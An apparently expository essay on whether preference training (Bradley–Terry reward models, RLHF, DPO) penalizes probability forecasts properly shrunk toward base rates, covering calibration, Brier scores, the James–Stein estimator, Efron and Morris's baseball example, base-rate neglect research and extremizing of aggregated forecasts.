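# Does preference training penalize forecasts that are properly shrunk toward the base rate?

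## Shrunk forecasts, calibration and preference training

Shrinkage means moving an estimate from what the noisy evidence alone suggests toward the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen in general. Preference training trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Shrunk forecasts are usually more accurate than unshrunk ones (the James–Stein result is the best-known theorem behind this), but they can look timid, and people comparing answers may prefer the bolder one. Some researchers blame preference training for making language models overconfident, while others blame it for making them too cautious.

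Suppose that 30% of bills that have just left committee in a state legislature become law that session, and that one such bill has a popular sponsor and friendly newspaper editorials. One answer lists these advantages and gives the bill an 80% chance of becoming law. A second answer lists the same advantages, adds that most bills at this stage fail and that editorials are a weak guide, and gives 60%. Many raters would probably think the first answer is better informed. But if about 60% of bills that look this promising become law, the second is more accurate over many such questions.

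### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the legislature has 100 bills at this stage. The bold forecaster gives the 40 that look promising an 80% chance of passing and the other 60 a 5% chance. Then 24 of the promising bills and 6 of the others pass, for a total of 30.

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The bold forecaster is not calibrated, since the 80% bills passed 60% of the time and the 5% bills passed 10% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gaps between probability and frequency, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11, where zero is perfect. Studies of language models mostly apply ECE to a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. For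 a yes-or-no question the two uses are equivalent, because a 5% chance that a bill passes is 95% confidence in the answer "no".

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over events. Lower is better. The score comes from weather forecasting, where people had disagreed for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950) took up the question in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 when the bill passes and 0.64 when it fails. Forecasting 80% for each of the 40 promising bills gives an average of 0.28, while forecasting 60% would have given 0.24. Some papers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

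The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is lowest only when q equals p, because the first term does not depend on q. Absolute error is not proper. A forecaster who believes 60% expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 60% but only 0.40 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that forecasters could not "game" the squared version.

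A forecaster can be calibrated but uninformative. Someone who answers 30% for every one of the 100 bills has an ECE of exactly zero and a Brier score of 0.21, while the bold forecaster is miscalibrated but has a better Brier score of about 0.168. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed the same problem in a simulated weather service. Over 10,000 rounds, one forecaster used the current state of the atmosphere and another issued the same long-run distribution every time. A standard calibration check, a histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, was essentially flat for both, as it should be for a calibrated forecaster.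 They recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) decomposes the Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast.

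| Forecasts for the 100 bills | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: 80% and 5% | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1675 |
| Shrunk: 60% and 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Base rate: 30% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Partial shrinkage removed the miscalibration and kept all the discrimination, while full shrinkage removed both. Recalibration can also reduce discrimination in real classifiers. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that earlier researchers had praised for its low calibration error. On a standard 100-category image dataset, the method cut average miscalibration by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. A change in ECE after training is therefore weak evidence about forecasting skill unless a proper score is reported with it.

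### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers begin with a base model, trained only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual next steps. Developers first teach the model, by example, to answer questions. They then have it produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. Many rating forms let the rater mark how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have often kept only the winner. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a drawback of pairwise data that it may hide the intensity of a preference. It also notes that a language model can do the rating but may pass on its own biases. The winning answer need not be correct, since, as Lambert stresses, it only has to be better than the alternative shown.

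The next step turns choices into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted split between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, and equal scores predict an even split. If raters pick the 80% forecast over the 60% forecast three times in four, the 80% forecast's score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points, to match their choices. Developers fit a reward model, a network that can score any answer, by adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula, which does not include whether the bill passed.

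In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model at first gave the bold and the shrunk answer equally often, and the bold one scored 1.1 higher. The ideal trained model would give the bold answer 75% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 0.5. With a weak enough penalty,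 the model can give the bold answer nearly always even if only a modest majority of raters prefer it.

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), defines an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original probability. It puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices. In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same objective, and any preference for bold answers in those choices affects both.

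Preference training is one of several methods developers now use to finish training a model. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. If a released model's forecasts are too extreme, any of these stages may be the cause.

Raters usually judge a forecast long before anyone knows the outcome. A rater who in January reads a forecast of a June legislative vote has only the answer's number, reasons and tone to go on. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF relies mostly on such immediate assessments, so an answer can earn a high rating by raising the rater's expectations instead of serving the rater well. They trained a small shopping assistant on feedback given at the end of the conversation. Satisfaction ratings rose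 during training, while the real value of the customers' decisions fell below the value of buying nothing. A language model played the customers and the assistant described products, so the experiment shows how the mechanism can work but does not show how people rate probabilities.

### Three things that look timid

Complaints about timid answers conflate shrinkage toward the base rate (defined above), hedging toward 50%, and verbal hedging. Hedging toward 50% means reporting a probability closer to 50% than the forecaster's information warrants. A verbal hedge is a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe", with or without a number. Laurie Wilson, writing on forecast verification, uses "hedging" differently, to mean any move from a flat yes or no to a probability. Hedging in this sense can be honest, and Wilson observes that forecasts that avoid the extremes often get better Brier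 scores.

In the example of the bill, shrinkage and hedging toward 50% are hard to tell apart because both bring 80% down to something like 60%. They are easier to distinguish when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose 2% of companies of a certain type go bankrupt within a year, and one of them has just lost a large customer. A naive reading of the news puts its chance of bankruptcy at 20%. A forecaster who thinks such news deserves half weight can average the two figures in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Their midpoint on the logarithmic scale is odds of 1 to 14 (14 is the square root of 49 × 4), or a probability of about 7%.

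The shrunk forecast is 43 points from 50%, compared with 30 for the naive one. Shrinkage has raised confidence in "no bankruptcy" from 80% to 93%. Hedging toward 50%, with half weight on the news and half on an even chance, would instead have raised the probability of bankruptcy from 20% to 33%. If one such company in 15 does go bankrupt, the shrunk forecast has an average Brier score of 0.062, the naive one 0.080 and the hedged one 0.133. So extremity, the distance of a probability from 50%, is a poor guide to whether a forecast has been shrunk.

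Hedging can change the wording of a forecast without changing its probability. "It's hard to say, but I'd put it at 7%" and "7%" are the same forecast, but a rater may prefer one of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it computes for its next words, the confidence it states when asked, and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly calibrated in another. Several groups have reported a loss of calibration after preference training, so any account of their results should specify which signal they measured.

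### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would show raters two answers to the same forecasting question, with the same reasoning, length and tone, but with a shrunk forecast in one and an unshrunk forecast in the other. No published study appears to have done this. In the closest study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to copies of the same answer and found that reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score. But the scores expressed confidence that an existing answer was right and had no connection to any base rate, and the judges were reward models, not people.

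A preference among raters is also only half of the case. The other half is a change in the trained model, which calls for comparing the same model immediately before and after preference training, on questions whose outcomes later became known. The questions have to include both common and rare events. Suppose that before training the model gives well-shrunk forecasts of 60% for the bill and 7% for the bankruptcy. Different preferences in the training data would then leave different marks (the figures are illustrative):

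| What the training favors | Bill (base rate 30%) | Bankruptcy (base rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unshrunk readings of the evidence | 60% rises to 80% | 7% rises to 20% |
| Extreme probabilities | 60% rises to 80% | 7% falls to 3% |
| Hedging toward 50% | 60% falls to 55% | 7% rises to 20% |

Researchers who used only questions like the bill could not distinguish a penalty on shrinkage from a preference for extreme numbers, and those who used only rare events could mistake the same penalty for hedging. They also need to know the outcomes, because a model may start out too close to the base rate, and moving away from it would then improve its forecasts. Training penalizes proper shrinkage if forecasts move away from the base rate toward the naive reading of the evidence and their Brier score gets worse.

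## Why the most accurate forecast is less extreme than the evidence

Suppose that students' long-run average scores on a type of test are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Luck shifts each individual score by an amount that is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. One student scores 80 on a first test, and a forecaster has to predict that student's average over many later tests.

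A score of 80 could come from a student who really does average 80 and had no luck, or from a student who averages 65 and had 15 points of luck. The lucky 65-point student is about nine times as likely. Students who average 80 are three standard deviations above the mean and very rare, while an average of 65 and 15 points of luck are each only 1.5 standard deviations out. No other way of dividing the 30 extra points between ability and luck is as likely as the even split, so the best forecast is 65. The general formula is

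forecast = mean + w × (observation − mean), where w = spread² / (spread² + noise²).

The spread is the standard deviation of the students' long-run averages, and the noise is the standard deviation of luck. Here w is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. The forecast would be 74 if the noise were 5, as on a more reliable test, and 56 if the noise were 20.

A forecaster who repeats each student's first score makes errors equal to the luck in that score, so the mean squared error is 100. Moving each forecast halfway to 50 halves the error from luck, which cuts its contribution to the mean squared error to a quarter, or 25. It also removes half of every student's real distance from the mean, which adds another 25. The total mean squared error is 50, half that of the raw scores and the lowest for any value of w.

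The shrunk forecasts also vary less than the results they predict. The variance of the students' long-run averages (100) is the sum of the variance of the best forecasts (50) and their mean squared error (50). About 23 students in 1,000 will average above 70, but the forecaster will predict such an average for only 2 in 1,000. Nobody with only the first scores could achieve a lower mean squared error, but someone comparing the forecasts with the results might still call the forecaster timid.

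### Stein's theorem

The forecaster in this example knew the mean and the spread in advance. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that shrinkage can help even someone who knows neither. Stein considered several unknown quantities, each measured once with independent normal noise of variance 1, and judged estimates by the sum of their squared errors. The usual method estimates each quantity by its measurement. A method is inadmissible if another does at least as well for all possible true values and better for some. Stein showed that the usual method is admissible for one or two quantities but inadmissible for three or more. He had believed otherwise, and thanked the statisticians John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to "break down my conviction" that the usual method must be admissible.

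Stein argued informally that when there are many quantities, the measurements taken together almost certainly lie farther from any starting point chosen in advance than the true values do. Noise adds about 1 per quantity to the sum of the measurements' squared distances from that point. We can use the sum to estimate how much farther away the measurements are, and so how much to pull them back toward the point.

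In 1961 James and Stein published a simple formula for doing this. For k quantities with measurements X₁ to X_k and advance guesses m₁ to m_k, the estimate of quantity i is

m_i + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (X_i − m_i), where S is the sum of all the (X_j − m_j)².

The formula moves the measurements a lot when they lie close to the guesses and hardly at all when they lie far away, because S is then large. With 18 quantities, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 18. The James–Stein estimates reduce this to 2 if the guesses are exactly right, and to at most 10.5 if the true values typically differ from the guesses by as much as the noise. Even with very bad guesses, the expected total stays slightly below 18.

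A derivation in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) is the easiest way to see why at least three quantities are needed. If the true values follow a normal distribution around the guesses, the ideal estimate removes a fixed fraction of each measurement's distance from its guess. That fraction depends on the spread of the true values, which is unknown, but (k − 2)/S equals it on average. With two quantities, k − 2 is zero and the formula leaves the measurements unchanged. Replacing k − 2 with another constant would not help, because with one or two quantities S is close to zero so often that the average of 1/S is infinite.

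The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error, even when the quantities are unrelated, but not a better estimate of any particular quantity. The guarantee also depends on how errors are scored, and Stein noted that shrinking may bring little or no improvement for someone who cares only about the largest single error. The theorem also assumes normal noise of a known size, which does not describe evidence about whether a bill will pass. For yes-or-no forecasts the theorem is an analogy, and the direct reason to shrink is the better Brier score in the example of the bills.

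### Learning how much to shrink

Robbins used the name "empirical Bayes" for methods that estimate from the data what a Bayesian forecaster would have to know beforehand. Efron describes these methods as typically assuming that the true values come from some hidden distribution and using all the observations to estimate it. In the test example, a teacher might know how noisy the test is but not how much students differ. If the class's scores have a variance of about 200 and luck accounts for 100, real differences account for the other 100, so the teacher should halve each student's distance from the mean. The James–Stein formula makes a similar calculation. With 18 students and a known mean of 50, its expected squared error per student is about 56, compared with 50 for a forecaster who also knows how much students differ and 100 for the raw scores.

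Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, predicting their batting averages for the rest of it. A batting average is the proportion of official attempts, or at-bats, that produce a hit, so .400 means 40%. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, a known star, because an exceptional player should make the test harder for a shrinkage method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats in either of two weekly tables.

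Forty-five at-bats are weak evidence of a player's ability, because luck alone gives a .265 hitter's average a standard deviation of about .066. Efron and Morris rescaled the averages so that the noise had a variance of about 1, then shrank them toward the group average. Estimating the group average from the same data uses up one degree of freedom, so the formula has k − 3 instead of k − 2, where k is the number of players, and the method needs at least four players. The shrinkage removed 79% of each player's distance from the group average.

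| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunk ones. Shrinkage brought the estimate closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The shrunk estimates ranged from .239 to .290, while the players' averages for the rest of the season ranged from .200 to .346, so here too the better forecasts varied less than the results.

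We can't tell from one group of ballplayers how large the gain usually is, and players in the same league are fairly similar, which favors shrinkage. But statisticians at the time expected a much smaller gain. Tukey said in 1972 that it would be no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris wrote that they had expected Stein's result to bring a rush of applications. They listed reasons it had not, including long familiarity with the usual estimates and a feeling that the gain could not be worth the trouble.

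The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how good the evidence is in each case. Efron and Morris applied a version of the method to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the rate expected from its age distribution, but the standard error was 30 percentage points, and the method cut the estimate to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. Without the standard errors, a reader might think the method had treated the two cities inconsistently.

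### When shrinkage makes a forecast worse

Stein pointed out that reducing the total error has to increase the error for some of the quantities. The worst case is a single outlier among many ordinary cases. Suppose 99 quantities are zero, one is 10, and the noise has a variance of 1. The squared measurements add up to about 200, so the formula shrinks each measurement by about half. The squared error for each of the 99 ordinary quantities falls from 1 to about 0.25. The estimate for the outlier falls from around 10 to around 5, which raises its squared error from 1 to about 25. The total squared error still halves, from 100 to 50. In general, with k quantities, shrinkage can make the expected squared error for one of them about k/4 times as large.

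Shrinking can increase the expected error for unusual individuals even when the forecaster knows the true base rate and spread, as Efron and Morris noted in earlier work. In the test example, shrinking by half gives a larger expected error for the one student in twelve whose long-run average is more than about 17 points from 50. But the forecaster cannot identify these students from their scores. For about 86% of students who score 80, a forecast of 65 is closer to their long-run average than a forecast of 80.

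Efron and Morris proposed a compromise called limited translation. It shrinks each estimate as the James–Stein formula would, but never by more than a fixed distance, so ordinary cases move the full amount and extreme ones stay most of their original distance from the overall average. For the ballplayers, one version set the limit at about two-thirds of a standard deviation of the noise. In theory, this keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error and lowers the worst expected squared error for any one player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to 1.5 times. Clemente's estimate became .351, very close to his actual .346.

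The limit made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, a New York catcher who started the season at .178 and hit .316 afterward. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the compromise stopped at .218. Total squared error under the compromise was about 5.8, a little worse than under full shrinkage. A looser limit gave about 4.5, the best result, although with 18 players this ranking could easily be chance.

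Suppose a rater in April 1970 has to choose between two answers about Clemente, one forecasting .400 and the other .290. The advantage of shrinkage appears only across many players, and the rater sees one. A rater who knew Clemente's record from earlier seasons would be right to object that .290 was too low. Clemente's own past is a better base rate than the average of 18 players, and using it would put the best forecast between the two answers. A rater who objected to .290 only because .400 is an impressive start would have to make the same objection to the .286 forecast for Frank Robinson, who started at .378 and hit .298 for the rest of the season. A preference for the less shrunk answer can therefore come from knowledge about the case or from neglect of the base rate, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

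### Why people do not shrink by themselves

Psychologists have good evidence that people neglect base rates when they make predictions. Kahneman and Tversky (1973, *On the Psychology of Prediction*) argued that people predict the outcome that most resembles the evidence, and so give too little weight to the base rate and the quality of the evidence. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather unsociable student who liked science fiction, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The likelihood rankings correlated at 0.97 with another group's rankings of how similar Tom was to a typical student in each field.

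These students did not even trust the evidence. The sketch supposedly came from projective tests (personality tests that use ambiguous images), and they estimated that predictions from such tests were right only 23% of the time. In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that people like them made correct predictions from short personality sketches 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group's rankings should have been much closer to the base rates. Its members reported less confidence in their first choices (an average of 56%, compared with 70%), but their rankings were not significantly closer to the base rates.

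In another experiment, participants read five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from a file on 100 people, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. The experimenters told one group that the file held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, this difference in base rates should make the odds of "engineer" 5.44 times as high in the second group, so a description that warrants a probability of 50% with 30 engineers warrants 84% with 70. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. When participants had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%.

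One of the descriptions, of a capable and popular man named Dick, contained nothing relevant to whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. The median answer was 50% in both groups, when it should have been the base rate, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. People moved away from the base rate and toward 50%, so neglecting the base rate does not always make forecasts bolder.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that when people predicted numerical outcomes, such as a student's grades, they did not shrink their forecasts properly and hardly took the reliability of the evidence into account. According to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, people's forecasts were no less extreme than their evaluations of the evidence. In terms of the test example, someone who found the evidence as impressive as a score of 80 would forecast about 80.

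All of these participants made their own predictions, and none chose between a shrunk and an unshrunk forecast made by someone else. The experiments therefore give a reason to expect raters to prefer the unshrunk forecast, but they do not measure that preference. In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) later warned against reading too much into the errors. They wrote that many adults lack generally valid intuitions about base rates and regressive prediction, but that people do not fail every problem of this kind. They cited an experiment in which participants became sensitive to base rates and to the reliability of evidence when they answered a series of problems that differed only in those respects.

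They also distinguished people who do not accept a rule from people who accept it but fail to notice that it applies. Most squash players they asked thought that the length of a game made no difference to the better player's chances. Nearly all changed their minds when told that a fluke is less likely over more points. If raters neglect base rates partly because they fail to notice that base rates apply, they might prefer an answer that explains why it stays near the base rate to one that only gives the lower number.

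### When a forecast should move away from the average

Shrinkage can leave a group forecast too cautious even when every member of the group has shrunk correctly. Suppose two teachers give the same student separate tests, and the student scores 80 on both. Each teacher, knowing only one score, forecasts 65, so their average is also 65. A person who saw both scores would forecast 70, because averaging two tests halves the variance of the luck and so raises w from one half to two thirds. Each teacher shrank the forecast further because they lacked a second score, which the other teacher had. Moving the average away from the base rate to correct for this is called extremizing.

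Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, gave this as one explanation of why averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. They stressed that the individual forecasters need not be making any mistake and can be well calibrated. The other explanation is the shape of the probability scale. If the best available forecast is 99%, a forecaster's random error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by many, so errors drag the average toward the middle. This affects the mean of the forecasts but not the median. Baron and colleagues used the formula

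extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds of p by a. When a is 1, nothing changes. An average forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, and with a = 1.73 it becomes odds of about 4.3 to 1, or 81%.

They tried this on 80 two-option questions from a tournament in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events. For participants who rated themselves as less expert on a question, the best value of a for the mean forecast was 3.08, which improved the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139. For the more expert half, the best value was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. The more expert participants presumably thought they were missing less information and shrank their forecasts less. Median forecasts also needed correction in both groups, but less than mean forecasts did. The researchers chose these values after the outcomes were known, so the improvements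 are the largest the formula could have produced on these questions. In other data, they found that the best a was sometimes below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when an average should be made less extreme instead.

Baron and colleagues assumed that forecasters shrink toward 50%. If they shrink toward some other base rate, the correction should move the average away from that base rate. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proposed this for numerical forecasts, where the reference point is the overall mean of the quantity. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, then asked how far to move when nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If all of them know the same things, the average needs no correction. If each has a separate piece of the answer, it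 may need a very large one. Their formula is

extremized forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − base rate).

The value of d with the best worst-case guarantee is about 1.29 for two forecasters and rises toward the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. This assumes, roughly, that each additional forecaster's information is worth less than the last one's. For the two teachers, the ideal value is 1.33, because the forecast should be 20 points above the mean instead of 15. With seven forecasters, plain averaging guarantees about 25% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with everyone's information could achieve, and extremizing guarantees about 31%.

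The choice of reference point can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose a group's average forecast is 40% for an event with a base rate of 30%. Multiplying the forecast's log-odds by 1.73 moves it away from 50%, down to 33%. Multiplying its log-odds distance from the base rate by the same factor raises it to 48%. If the forecasters each had separate evidence that the event was more likely than usual, 48% is the sensible answer, even though it is closer to 50% than the original average was.

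In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) compared the two versions on 899 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Averaging the log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing away from 50% improved it to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. Sevilla calculated the 36% from the same questions, so a forecaster could not have known it in advance. Neyman cautioned that the proof concerns numerical quantities and may not carry over to log-odds, and recommended choosing the factor from data.

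All these corrections apply to groups whose members know different things. Several answers from one language model draw on the same training and often the same news articles, so there is less reason to extremize their average. The argument from pooled information gives no reason to make a single answer more extreme than the properly shrunk forecast.

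## What pairwise comparison rewards in theory

Reporting the properly shrunk probability gives a forecaster the best expected Brier score, but a different number may be more likely to make a rater prefer the forecaster's answer to a rival's. The best number for winning that comparison depends mainly on whether the rater already knows the outcome and how many events the rater judges at once.

### When the rater does not know the outcome

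Suppose a rater in January compares forecasts of a legislative vote in June. The rater has a rough probability b in mind and thinks that forecasts near b look accurate, but also has some taste for extremity. (The experiments on human advisers, below, bear on whether people have such a taste.) For an event that the rater thinks more likely than not, a simple model of the value the rater places on a forecast q is

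value = −(q − b)² + t × (q − ½).

The squared term is the extra Brier score that the rater expects from q compared with b. The number t is the strength of the taste for extremity. With t = 0.1, the rater would accept a Brier score 0.01 worse in exchange for a forecast 10 points farther from 50%. Raising q slightly changes the first term at the rate −2(q − b) and the second at the rate t. The two cancel at

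q = b + t/2,

so with t = 0.1 the best report is 5 points above the rater's own belief. For an event that the rater thinks unlikely, it is 5 points below.

The forecaster's belief p does not appear in this formula. The best report differs from p by (b − p) + t/2, where b − p is the disagreement between rater and forecaster. In the bill example, the shrunk forecast is 60% and a rater who neglects the base rate believes 80%, so the best report is 85%. Of the 25 extra points, 20 come from the rater's neglect of the base rate. Reporting 85% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.30. In the bankruptcy example, the shrunk forecast is 7% and the naive reading is 20%. Neglect of the base rate raises the best report by 13 points and the taste for extremity lowers it by 5, which gives 15%. If the rater also believed 7%, the best report would be 2%.

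The forecast the rater values most has the best chance of winning here, whatever the rival answer is, so pairwise comparison adds no distortion beyond the rater's own beliefs and tastes. A rater who shared the forecaster's belief and had no taste for extremity would favor the honest forecast.

The 5-point figure assumes that the rater's belief stays fixed, but the reasons given with a forecast can change it. Suppose reading an answer moves the rater's belief halfway to the answer's number. The gap between the two then halves, the squared penalty falls to a quarter, and the best report is 20 points beyond the rater's original belief. A rater who fully believed each answer could prefer the bolder one without any taste for extremity. Taken at face value, a 70% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a 95% forecast has a score of 0.0475, so the 95% forecast seems to come from a better-informed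 forecaster.

### When the rater knows the outcome

Now suppose the rater waits for the outcome and picks whichever forecast was closer. If the true chance of an event is 70% and the two forecasts are 70% and 95%, the bolder forecast is closer whenever the event happens, so it wins 70% of the time. But its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.2725 compared with 0.21 for the honest 70% forecast. The rater's pick doesn't record that the bolder forecast's score is better by 0.0875 when it wins and worse by 0.4125 when it loses.

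When the rater knows the outcome, a forecast of 71% beats a rival's 70% exactly as often as 95% or 100% would. A forecaster who doesn't know the rival's number but thinks the event more likely than not should report 100%, which no rival can exceed, whether their actual belief is 51% or 99%. For a bankruptcy with a 7% chance, the best report is 0%, below even the base rate of 2%. A rater who knows the outcome thus rewards extreme probabilities. A rater who neglects base rates instead rewards forecasts that follow the evidence without shrinking toward the base rate.

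The incentive changes if the rater compares total scores over many events. Suppose the events all have the same chance, one forecaster always says q, and the other always says some lower number r. If a proportion f of the events happen, the higher forecast's average Brier score minus the lower one's is

(q − r) × (q + r − 2f).

The higher forecast therefore wins when f is greater than the midpoint of q and r. The midpoint of 70% and 95% is 82.5%, so over ten independent events the 95% forecast wins only if nine or ten of them happen. Its chance of winning is about 15% over ten events, compared with 49% over two and less than 1% over a hundred. The decline is uneven because the number of events that happen must be a whole number.

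We might expect a large set of training comparisons to work like a long series of events and so favor the honest forecaster. It does not, if each comparison covers one event and counts equally. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters' choices depend on something the reward model cannot see, which they call hidden context. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula then ranks answers by their average probability of beating the other answers. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. An outcome that was unknown when the model wrote its forecast fits the definition of hidden context. If a model gives three different forecasts for events with a true chance of 70%, the rule ranks them as follows:

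| Forecast | Average win rate against the other two | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.25 |

The forecast with the worst Brier score gets the highest reward, and more data would make this ranking more certain. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings learns the average rating instead. If the ratings were Brier scores, that model would rank the honest forecast first.

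Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two small language models on comparisons of this kind. Each model wrote two forecasts, with reasoning, for each of about 9,400 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers ranked the forecast closer to the outcome above the other, so 4% ranked above 8% if the event did not happen, and then trained the models on these rankings with DPO. Squaring the errors does not change which of two forecasts is closer, so the rankings do not include the heavier penalty for overconfidence that the researchers attribute to squared error.

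On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score of one model, Phi-4, improved from 0.221 to 0.200. A control version trained on randomly ranked pairs scored 0.214. The share of Phi-4's forecasts within about 22 points of the outcome rose from 21% to 36%, while the share that missed by more than 71 points rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. The other model changed in the same way. Bolder forecasts would increase both shares. The better average suggests that the original models were too cautious, that training helped them predict the direction of events correctly more often, or both. So training that favors extreme forecasts can still improve a model that starts out too cautious.

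These scores do not show whether the models became better calibrated. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used reinforcement learning instead of ranked pairs, did measure calibration. Averaging seven forecasts from its best model gave a Brier score of 0.190 and an ECE of 0.062, but on a different set of Polymarket questions.

### How training amplifies a preference

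Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the bolder answer by e^(0.85/β). With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the value Turtel and colleagues used, the multiplier is about 4,800. A model that gave the bolder answer 1% of the time before training would give it about 98% of the time afterward. A 55% win rate would multiply the odds by only about 7.

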